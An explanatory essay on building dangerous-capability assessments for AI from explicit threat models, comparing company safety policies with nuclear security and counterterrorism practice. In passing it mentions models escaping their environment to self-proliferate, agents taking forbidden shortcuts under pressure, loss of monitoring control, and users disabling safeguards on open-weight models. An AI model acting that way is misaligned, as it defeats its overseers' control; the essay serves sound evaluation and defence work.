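# Deriving dangerous capability assessments from explicit threat models

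## What is a threat model, and why start an assessment from one?

A dangerous capability assessment is a set of tests that developers, governments or outside researchers run on an AI system to find out whether it could contribute to serious harm, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or the production of a biological weapon. The results inform decisions about whether to release the system, to whom, and with what safeguards. Testers cannot let the system attempt the real harm, so they have to pick substitute tasks. A score on those tasks means little unless someone has first worked out how the harm would happen. This account, called a threat model, describes who acts, with what resources, through which steps, against which defences, and with what result.

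Testers look at a model's capability, which is what it can do, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has several options. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate evaluations for each. When a criminal misuses a model, the criminal supplies the intention, so testers mostly need to know the model's capability and how reliably it refuses to help. When the AI system itself is the source of the harm, they need to know both its capability and its propensity.

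Some researchers reserve "threat" for cases with an attacker. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who intends harm. AI safety researchers often use the term more widely. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents (models that act through software tools), the threat actor is the agent itself. It has no malicious aim, but it may take a forbidden shortcut under pressure, such as a deadline. In this wider sense, the actor can be a person, a group or an AI system, and harms that build up gradually may have no single actor.

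### An invoice fraud in five steps

In an invented example, two criminals want a company to pay a supplier's invoice into an account they control. They choose a firm, gather information about it, win an employee's trust, redirect a payment, and move the money. These five steps form the harm pathway, the sequence that leads from intention (or, in other cases, malfunction) to harm.

People committed this sort of fraud long before language models existed. The baseline is what the two criminals could achieve without the AI system under assessment, and uplift is the improvement the system gives them. A model that writes excellent emails gives them little uplift if they already write such emails themselves.

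Nobody can ethically test the third step on a real employee who might lose their job as a result, so testers need a proxy task, which is a safe, scorable substitute for the harmful one. Shevlane and colleagues describe a proxy task that Google DeepMind built for manipulation, a game called "Make-me-say" in which the model has to lead an unsuspecting conversation partner into saying a particular word.

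A low score in such a game may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough at elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or take some other action. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how testers measure a model's performance on proxy tasks to get strong evidence of where it stands relative to a threshold. The paper says that choosing relevant tasks takes "an enormous amount of threat modeling" because thresholds can be fairly abstract.

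### The parts of a threat model

The *actor* comes first because much else depends on it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that software developers with no security training might use to attack critical infrastructure. The official then narrows the actor to insiders, developers who already work at the facilities. The assessment no longer needs to test general programming, since these people can program, or researching the target from outside, since they know the place. It still needs to test the ability to move from machine to machine inside a network while still running malicious code. An assessor who had not named the actor could have spent the whole budget testing skills the attacker already had. Similarly, in the invoice fraud example, if one of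 the criminals works in the firm's accounts office, they barely need to gather information.

The actor's *aim* determines what counts as success. Stealing a firm's money is enough for a thief but not for someone who wants to ruin the firm, so a tester needs a stated aim to score the task in a principled way. The actor's *resources* (skill, money, time, equipment) determine how many attempts the model should get and how much a human should help it. If the resources aren't specified, one tester might allow an afternoon and another a month, and their scores would not be comparable.

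Leaving out the *target* wastes effort on scenarios that cannot occur. Gekker and colleagues point out that an official whose jurisdiction has no nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario. Leaving out the target can also hide differences in difficulty, because defrauding a family business with one bookkeeper is a different problem from defrauding a multinational with a payments department.

When designers do not write down the steps, they tend to test whatever is easiest to score. Touzet and colleagues found this pattern in published attempts to quantify AI risk, where the choice of what to measure depended more on the measurements available than on any causal scenario. For the invoice fraud, designers could test persuasive writing thoroughly without testing how the money is moved.

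Whether a skill is useful to the actor depends on the *defences* they face. Gekker and colleagues observe that malicious code will probably do no damage in a monitored network if basic security products would catch it, so their threshold requires the code to evade standard products. The *role of the AI* matters just as much. A model that answers the criminals' questions needs a different test from one that runs the correspondence on its own, and a result on the first test does not show how a model would do on the second.

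A threat model must specify the kind and size of the *harm*. Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, and a skill that is sufficient for one theft may be far from sufficient to cause damage on that scale. If designers don't specify the size, they cannot say which scores are worrying.

The remaining part of a threat model is *what would happen without the AI*. Company policies define this baseline differently, in ways that change results. METR, which evaluates advanced models, reproduces the relevant passages in its comparison of these policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices in biology and chemistry compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures additional expected harm compared with a baseline without generative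 AI. Under either rule, a new model can count as dangerous even if a rival already on the market is just as helpful. An assessor who used the rival as the baseline would find almost no uplift from the same model with the same scores.

### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

A complete threat model still leaves open how worried to be. For that, AI researchers have borrowed a definition from engineering. According to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? They wrote each answer as a triplet and defined risk as the whole set of them:

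R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. People often shorten this to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 million and a certain loss of £1,000 have the same product, but a small firm would survive losing £1,000 and might not survive losing £1 million. They therefore kept probability and consequence separate. The analyst orders the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. This produces a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the whole curve, not its average.

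Kaplan and Garrick also answered an objection that applies to any threat model. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents, had complained that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so every analysis is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and proposed an extra category for everything the analysts had not thought of, with a probability based on the available evidence. They added that the alternatives to building reactors have the same problem.

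Their distinction between hazard and risk helps explain the role of capability scores. A hazard is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is very risky in a rowing boat but much less so on a liner. Touzet and colleagues treat model capabilities as hazards, or sources of risk, and capability scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood.

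Suppose a model does very well on a test of winning trust, which is one step in the invoice fraud. The score is evidence of how likely that step is to succeed if somebody attempts it with the model's help, which is only one factor in the probability of one scenario. The assessor needs other evidence to estimate how many criminals will try, whether the firm will stop the payment, and how large the loss would be. Shevlane and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend). In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the assessor sets the probability of an attempt to one. This provides a reasonable safety margin but does not estimate how likely the harm is.

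Gekker and colleagues advise relying mainly on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) as quantitative limits on such things as the likelihood or severity of an outcome. Experts reading the results need to agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold, so any argument about where to set it should happen before the test. This advice is compatible with the criticism from Touzet and colleagues as long as the threshold is based on an explicit threat model. The designers then state in advance who would try to cause harm, against what defences and with what resulting loss, and others can dispute those assumptions. Without such a statement, nobody can tell why the threshold is where it is.

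### From a list of capabilities to company policies

"Model evaluation for extreme risks", by Shevlane and colleagues, did much to set the agenda for assessing dangerous capabilities in AI. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to escape its environment and keep copies of itself running. By the time it was published, ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

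The nine items are skills, listed without actors, targets or defences. Shevlane and colleagues wanted the tests, taken together, to cover as many plausible threat models as possible. They expected that nobody could anticipate every pathway to harm, and that the danger would depend partly on things outside the AI system, such as how resilient society is.

Companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, starting with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework were out by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to evaluate their models for severe risks. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. The most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The policies start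 from threat models. Google DeepMind, for example, identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one.

### Working back from an outcome: Meta's framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts further back, with the harm. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the current version in April as an update of Meta's earlier Frontier AI Framework. Meta's staff name a catastrophic outcome, then use threat modelling, partly in workshops with outside experts, to find causal pathways that could lead to it, which Meta calls threat scenarios. For each scenario, they identify the capabilities and propensities a model would need and choose evaluations to judge whether a given model could "substantially contribute". Meta says it works in this order because the outcomes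 it wants to prevent change more slowly than the abilities of models.

Meta requires an outcome to meet four criteria. Testers must be able to simulate a causal pathway to it. The harm must be large and devastating. It must be "net new", meaning nobody could cause it at that scale or cost using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Its effects must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes harms that unfold gradually; Meta handles those through other processes. For loss of control over AI systems, Meta works back from an outcome that comes before the final catastrophe, such as losing the ability to monitor a running system, because it considers many of the eventual harms hard to foresee.

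The two invoice fraudsters would fail the second criterion because one firm's loss is not catastrophic. The framework does cover large-scale fraud, under the label Cyber 3. The outcome is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through long-running fraud, extortion and scams. In the threat scenario, criminals use automation to greatly expand such scams, at much lower cost or in much less time than they could without frontier AI. Meta's examples of enabling capabilities include running very large numbers of accounts and moving funds with little human labour. To assess a model, Meta identifies the largest bottlenecks in current criminal operations, which are the steps whose difficulty largely determines whether the whole pathway succeeds, and designs an evaluation and a threshold for each.

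Meta gives no figures for Cyber 3, but it does for the scenarios about breaking into networks and exploiting software flaws. Testing for those scenarios starts with a set of simple hacking exercises. If a model's chance of solving an exercise within ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and tests no further. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional "high" rating, which blocks deployment until Meta has run harder tests, such as an intrusion into a simulated corporate network with standard defences.

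Small changes in wording move these thresholds. METR's excerpts show that Meta's earlier framework defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. "Substantially contribute" is a lower bar, because a model can contribute substantially to a crime that its users could have committed without it.

Cyber 3, the fraud scenario, also lacks parts of a threat model. Meta does not put an amount on "significant financial loss" or give an actor profile, whereas its chemical and biological scenarios distinguish small groups with low or moderate skill from well-resourced experts. Meta is withholding the detailed steps and tasks of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency with security, so outsiders can follow the reasoning from outcome to scenario but cannot check whether the tests match the steps.

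## What can be learned from nuclear security and counterterrorism?

Nuclear regulators also keep parts of their threat models secret, but they have been writing them for much longer than AI companies have. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, American regulations have since 1979 contained a design basis threat, an official description of the adversary that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. The Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, requires plant owners to defend against that adversary "with high assurance".

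### From intelligence to defences

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) sets out the procedure for governments. Intelligence agencies, police, armed forces and the nuclear regulator first pool what they know about possible attackers. The guide lists twenty attributes to consider for each attacker, including numbers, weapons, funding, planning skills, willingness to die and access to insiders. Officials also consider credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated.

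They then screen the list of adversaries. They identify the targets where theft or sabotage could have unacceptable radiological consequences, and drop any adversary who could not cause such consequences. They may also drop an adversary with neither motive nor intention, although the IAEA urges caution if the adversary is highly capable. They record the reasons for each exclusion so they can reconsider it if new information arrives.

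Officials must not exclude an adversary from the design basis threat on the grounds that the site's existing guards would defeat it. If they did, the owner could later dismiss the guards, since the design basis threat would no longer include anyone the guards were needed to stop. An AI company would make the same mistake if it left a criminal group out of its threat model because its AI system currently refuses to help such people.

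Officials sort the remaining adversaries into types and write a profile of each. The attributes in a profile must be ones that could realistically occur together, so officials cannot combine the worst attribute of every group on the list. They then adjust the profiles for policy reasons. They may assume stronger attackers to allow for poor intelligence or future threats, or weaker ones because of the burden the defences would place on society. Finally, they tailor the profiles to particular sites and consult the people affected.

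*Purpose and scope*, a section of the online federal code (eCFR), contains the public part of the American version. For sabotage, it describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to hit. They may attack in several groups through different entrances, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. The threat also includes vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. The public text omits the number of attackers and the size of the bombs.

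A design basis threat describes the attackers but not the steps of an attack. For the most dangerous sites, the IAEA suggests that the regulator give this description to each owner. The owner then works out credible attack scenarios for the site, designs defences against them and submits a plan for approval. For less dangerous sites, the regulator can work out the scenarios itself and tell owners what to install. This saves owners the expense of employing threat analysts, but the defences fit each site less closely.

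The NRC has also staged mock attacks on power plants since 1991. After September 2001 it increased their frequency from once every eight years to once every three, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

### Timing an attack

Engineers can also estimate on paper whether a site would stop attackers. The IAEA recommends that each scenario include the attackers' likely route, the time they need to get past each barrier, and the probability of detection. Working through these figures is called adversary path analysis.

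In an invented example, saboteurs need one minute to get through a fence, four to cross a yard, four to break down a door and three to wreck a pump. Guards reach the pump five minutes after an alarm. The attack takes twelve minutes, so the alarm must sound within the first seven, by which point the saboteurs are halfway through the door. A fence sensor, which sounds at the start, and a door sensor, which sounds after five minutes, both leave the guards enough time. A sensor inside the pump room sounds after nine minutes, so the guards arrive two minutes too late however reliable the sensor is.

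Suppose the fence sensor detects 80% of intruders and the door sensor 50%. If the two fail independently, both miss an intruder 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5), which gives the guards a 90% chance of interrupting the attack. If they then have an 80% chance of winning the fight, the site has a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) of stopping the saboteurs. Perfect sensors would raise this only to 80%, so the owner might do better to spend the money on the guards.

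If the saboteurs have a tool that saves them three minutes, its effect depends on where it saves the time. In the yard, it changes nothing, because the door alarm still leaves seven minutes. At the door, it cuts the time left after that alarm to four minutes, which is too short to help, so only the fence sensor counts and the site's chance falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A tester who measured only the time saved would rate a tool for the yard and a tool for the door as equally dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, similarly says that AI evaluators need to ask how a model's performance changes a credible threat pathway.

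The site might also have a loading bay where sensors detect only half of intruders in time. The chance of stopping an attack through the loading bay is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Saboteurs who know the site will use this route, so the site's owner should work with 0.40 rather than the average of the two routes.

### How strong should the attackers be?

All these figures depend on the attackers assumed in the design basis threat, and stronger attackers require more expensive defences. The NRC issued a tougher version in April 2003, in response to the attacks of September 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC developed it.

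According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), NRC staff changed some of their recommendations after the nuclear industry objected to including certain weapons. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but GAO concluded that the process still made it appear that the industry's view of what it could feasibly defend against had influenced how the threat was defined. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further, telling Congress in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that the report showed "inappropriate influence" by the industry.

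It is unclear from GAO's findings whether the industry or the intelligence changed the staff's minds, but the remedy is the same either way. GAO recommended that the NRC assign the collection of industry views to an office other than the one that assesses threats. The NRC moved that job to other branches, and decided that its threat staff would not seek outside views until they had given senior managers a first assessment. GAO also wanted the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for approving changes. The IAEA's later guide likewise has officials describe the adversaries first, and only then allows them to lower the attackers' assumed strength because of cost. If officials record both stages, a reader can tell how much of the reduction was due to cost.

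In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress also told the NRC to consider twelve factors when revising its definition of the threat, including large explosive devices and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The NRC's proposed revision included attackers who worked in several teams, arrived by water as well as land, and coordinated a vehicle bomb with another assault.

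Whatever threat officials require a plant to defend against, some adversaries will be too strong for a private guard force. The IAEA gives the state primary responsibility for defending against them and for planning that defence in advance, though the plant's owner may still have to help. American regulations have long set a similar limit by not requiring owners to protect reactors against attacks by an enemy of the United States. This rule arose from a fear that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. The limit lets owners know when their defences are sufficient, but it protects the public only if the government is ready to deal with threats beyond it.

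The argument over cost returned in June 2026, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed less prescriptive security rules. The agency expects them to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, almost all of it for the industry. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule would focus on credible threats. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) said the rule's "clear objective" was to save reactor owners money.

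By 2028, the NRC will also have plant owners run the mock attacks while it observes, and its inspectors will stop labelling the outcomes "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the exercises will be more realistic because owners know their plants better, and that dropping the labels will help both sides concentrate on learning. The NRC will still choose the target, but owners will help to plan the attacks on their own defences, and it will be harder to compare plants' results without the labels.

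### Adversaries who respond to defences

A design basis threat and the 0.72 in the example both assume that an attack takes place, so neither measures how likely one is. The US Department of Homeland Security tried to estimate that likelihood too, in a bioterrorism risk assessment completed in 2006. The department used probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed to analyze accidents in systems such as reactors, and asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US national academies, to review the work.

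The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, probability models that were needlessly complicated, and far more detail than the data could support. The committee also objected that the department had not modelled terrorists as intelligent adversaries, a flaw that correcting the mathematics would not have fixed.

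Unlike a pump failure, a terrorist attack is planned by someone who can study the target's defences before deciding whether to go ahead. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that this makes engineers' use of probabilistic risk assessment unjustified in general for terrorism, partly because decisions based on it do not hedge enough.

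Suppose analysts think that terrorists have an 80% chance of choosing site A and a 20% chance of choosing site B. An attack on either would succeed half the time and cost £100 million if it did. The government can afford to cut the chance of success to 10% at one site, or to 30% at both. If the analysts keep their 80% and 20% estimates fixed, protecting A looks best, with an expected loss of £18 million per attack compared with £30 million for protecting both. But terrorists who notice the new defences at A will attack B instead, where the expected loss is still £50 million. Protecting both sites would have kept the expected loss at £30 million whichever site they chose.

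Defenders of probabilistic methods replied that intelligence agencies watch terrorists continuously and, although their information is incomplete, are among the best sources on what terrorists intend. Analysts can therefore account for what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. One defender, Barry Ezell, complained that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations that he and his colleagues had already acknowledged. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that Ezell had not refuted any of their technical points.

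Brown and Cox added that asking analysts to allow for terrorists' knowledge may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know something the analysts do not. For example, if an alarm has failed at one of two sites and analysts cannot tell which, they might give each site a 50% chance of attack. A terrorist who has found the broken alarm will choose that site every time, and the analysts cannot work out which site it is by thinking more carefully about terrorists.

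Ezell's side is right that governments must judge which attacks are more likely, since they cannot defend everything equally. The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt the National Research Council's "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. As in the example of the two sites, analysts can make modest use of judgements about likelihood by working out the attackers' best response to each possible defence before comparing the defences.

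### What carries over to AI

AI assessors can avoid part of this problem by assuming, as nuclear regulators do, that somebody will try. Shevlane and colleagues make the same assumption in their rule of thumb. But assessors still don't know which pathway an attacker will choose. If a company tests its model on one kind of attack and blocks that use, some attackers will switch to another kind, so the risk falls by less than the company would estimate from the test alone.

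Path analysis is harder to transfer. A reactor's owner knows where the entrances are and can time how long it takes to break down a door, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know who will use it, for what, or against which target. After meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, held with the Frontier Model Forum, Lackner and Kara (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that it was unrealistic to design AI safeguards that would block every way of using a model to help attack a nuclear site, because models have so many uses and nuclear sites are varied and often secretive. An assessor can analyse a few example targets, but has no equivalent of a site plan to show whether they include the weakest route.

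The agreed description of the adversary transfers better to AI, since testers can specify an attacker's skills and resources without knowing the target. AI companies, however, lack the separation that GAO wanted. A company that writes its own threat model decides how capable the attackers are and also pays for the safeguards against them. It is like a reactor owner who both drafts the design basis threat and runs the mock attack.

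Lackner and Kara concluded that AI developers and the nuclear security community must share responsibility, much as owner and state do, and that most of the work will fall on the nuclear side. One reason is that a malicious user can easily disable the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nuclear sites will therefore have to plan for attackers who have capable AI, and to do that they need to know what current models can do. Developers, in turn, need to know which kinds of help would matter most to an attacker. Lackner and Kara found that the two communities had little contact, and recommended regular informal meetings where both could share sensitive information.

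## Whose abilities and resources should the assessment assume?

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests dividing the work of assessing chemical and biological weapons risks. Developers would test what their models can do, and government agencies, which know more about past attacks and current groups, would supply suitable threat profiles. This would give AI companies less say over how strong the assumed attacker is.

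An actor profile describes the actor's resources and aims, and one capability may need several profiles. For example, NIST says a criminal organisation and a nation state might use automated searching for software flaws in different ways.

### From actor profile to test settings

Each attribute of the actor corresponds to something testers have to decide.

| Attribute of the actor | What testers decide |
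|---|---|
| Skill | Whom to recruit |
| Money | How much participants can spend on materials, software and use of the model |
| Time | How long the trial lasts and how many attempts it allows |
| Equipment | Which tools and facilities participants can use |
| Team size | Whether participants work alone or together |
| Access to the model | Whether to test the public version, one without safeguards, or one that participants can retrain |
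| Tolerance of risk | Whether a plan that would probably get the actor caught or hurt still counts |
| Aim | What counts as success |

Suppose the two invoice fraudsters have no technical training, three months and £2,000. A matching trial would recruit pairs of people without technical training and give them a similar budget and deadline. A comparison group of similar pairs would get the same money, time and tools, but not the model.

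Few testers can run a trial for three months. If they test a project of several weeks in a few hours, NIST advises them to shrink the task or allow proportionally more time. It also recommends testing participants' skills at the start instead of relying on self-reports, and giving them time to learn to use the model. Laboratory trials should allow several attempts, because people typically improve a lot after their first failures. NIST also suggests examining the best performers closely, since the average can be modest even if the model helped a few people a great deal.

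An attacker's access to the model depends partly on skill. A capable attacker might get round the safeguards, build software tools around the model or retrain it on private data. Anthropic allowed for some of this in the tests reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanies the model. For much of the biological and chemical testing, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores.

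Risk tolerance is the hardest attribute to reproduce, because volunteers in a harmless trial do not risk prison or poisoning. Yet a model may change how much risk a person will accept. NIST points out that a model's help could make a complex process look manageable and reduce the need for accomplices. It suggests recording changes in participants' confidence and motivation as well as their success, although a volunteer's confidence is weak evidence of what a criminal would dare to do.

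### Two ways to describe attackers

For chemical and biological weapons, NIST separates states, which often have teams of scientists and specialised facilities, from everyone else. It describes three non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding and possible access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. Assessors can rate each actor separately on scientific experience, time, ability to obtain materials, and ability to use AI models.

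In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined how to stop people stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. They placed attackers on a single five-level scale and estimated which of 38 kinds of attack each level could carry out. The levels range from opportunistic criminals seeking money to nation-state operations with very large resources, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the same five levels to the theft of research know-how, so readers can compare the protection that weights and know-how need.

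A single scale works for attackers whose money, staff and skill tend to rise together. It works less well for NIST's lone scientist, who has plenty of skill but little money or staff.

RAND describes attackers who want to steal a model, and NIST describes attackers who want to use one to cause harm. An assessor may need both descriptions, because a state that can steal the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, while a small gang probably has to use the public service or a weaker model that anyone can download. An assessment that assumed a state weapons programme but tested only the public version would therefore need to explain why the state could not get anything better.

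### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons involve different actors. The first, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it.

The actor in CB-2 is a well-resourced team seeking novel weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches this threshold if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. There are perhaps hundreds of such specialists. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes.

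Anthropic uses exercises with human participants for both thresholds, but different automated tests for each. The CB-1 tests include long virology tasks and a set of virology questions with images. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the questions, while experts averaged 0.221. The CB-2 tests are problems in predicting and designing biological sequences, one of which lets Anthropic compare a model with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

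Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says it cannot be fully confident that the model passes the threshold. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, because the model rarely came up with new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. A team seeking a novel weapon needs more than answers to questions, so the model's high score on virology questions is consistent with this conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated three weeks later, reached the same two conclusions, partly because that model had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

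Anthropic has changed the actor in its higher threshold. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, according to the change log of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). In the May 2026 version, the threshold instead depends on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic described the May revision as a clarification and said its earlier reasons for ruling models out would still apply.

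Even so, the current wording leaves out a state that already employs such specialists and wants them to work faster. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.8 card that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people with existing expertise. To assess this risk, an evaluator would need to give specialists the model and measure the time they save, which is different from testing whether a team can manage without specialists.

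### Novices or experts?

The main argument for testing novices is that they are numerous and have the most to learn from a model. Experts are few, but they are already closer to success, so a little help may be enough.

Whether novices or experts add more risk depends on how many of each would try and how much the model changes each one's chance of success. If 1,000 novices would attempt an attack and a model raises each one's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.09 (1,000 × 0.00009). If ten experts would also try and the model raises each one's chance from 10% to 12%, that adds 0.2 (10 × 0.02), more than twice as much, even though the novices' chances grew tenfold and the experts' by only a fifth. With 5,000 novices, the novices would add 0.45, more than the experts.

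A trial can estimate the change in each person's chance of success, but not how many people would try. Government agencies are better placed to judge that.

Some of Anthropic's findings suggest that novices benefit less than a model's knowledge would imply. Mythos 5.1 tended to produce optimistic plans and to revise them only when someone objected. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others kept working from them. A group of Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help and found that they needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions. Reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

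One exercise suggests that an assessment limited to novices and leading specialists could miss trained scientists from neighbouring fields. In the exercise, which had a beneficial aim, five biologists with PhDs each teamed up with an expert in using language models to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell them from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task impossible without the model. Because there were only five teams and all of them used the model, the exercise cannot show how much the model added.

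Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, belonged to this middle group. It had money, laboratories and members with scientific degrees, but its attempts at biological weapons caused no known deaths. Its members' general scientific training had not given them every skill they needed. A model that filled such gaps could help a group like this more than a lone beginner, who would also lack the money and the laboratory.

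Recent misuse suggests a similar conclusion. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) describes scientists whose work with Claude, according to Anthropic, could have supported such weapons. WDBO, an American radio station, reported that the same Anthropic report covered many other kinds of misuse, by groups ranging from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propagandists.

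Such cases are a biased sample, because a company can report only the misuse it notices. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The cases are good evidence that assessors should not test only novices, but assessors can learn little from them about how common each kind of actor is.

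### Choosing the baseline

Testers also have to decide what the actor could use instead of the model. Suppose volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task. Of these, 5% succeed with textbooks alone and 10% with a search engine as well. Last year's best model raises this to 30%, and the new model to 36%. The new model's uplift is 31 percentage points over textbooks, 26 over the search engine, and 6 over last year's model.

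If testers compare each model only with the one before, small increases can add up to a large one without any single model causing alarm. For example, five successive gains of six points total thirty. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. In this example, withholding the newest model would deny only six points to someone who can still use the previous one.

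Companies have mostly chosen fixed baselines. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for CB-2, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. When experts rate how much Anthropic's models help them, however, a score of zero means no useful information beyond textbooks and simple web searches. The top score, four, means rare insights that a world-leading expert could provide. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of two, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields.

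Testers cannot easily recreate an earlier year in a trial. Search engines now often show AI-written answers above their results, so a comparison group with ordinary web access may be using a language model anyway. This would raise the group's success rate and make the new model's uplift look smaller. Testers can block those answers, but they cannot easily remove everything else that people have put online since 2021.

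Open-weight models complicate the comparison further, because two actors who begin on the same day with the same budget can have different baselines. Suppose the strongest existing model refuses dangerous requests and a weaker downloadable one does not. For a novice who cannot get past the refusals, the weaker model is the realistic alternative, but a skilled attacker might be able to use the stronger one.

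NIST recommends taking existing tools and models into account, and it also allows developers to assess a model by comparing it with an older one. If laboratory trials have shown that model A gives significant help, and model B does much worse than A on related questions, a developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. Anthropic used a similar argument for Opus 4.8. It skipped new trials with human participants because the model did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already judged to be below CB-2. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the assessment of the first model carries over to the second.

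### When the AI system is the actor

An AI system that causes harm on its own may have no motive in the ordinary sense, so testers measure its propensity to cause harm instead. Its permissions and access take the place of money and equipment.

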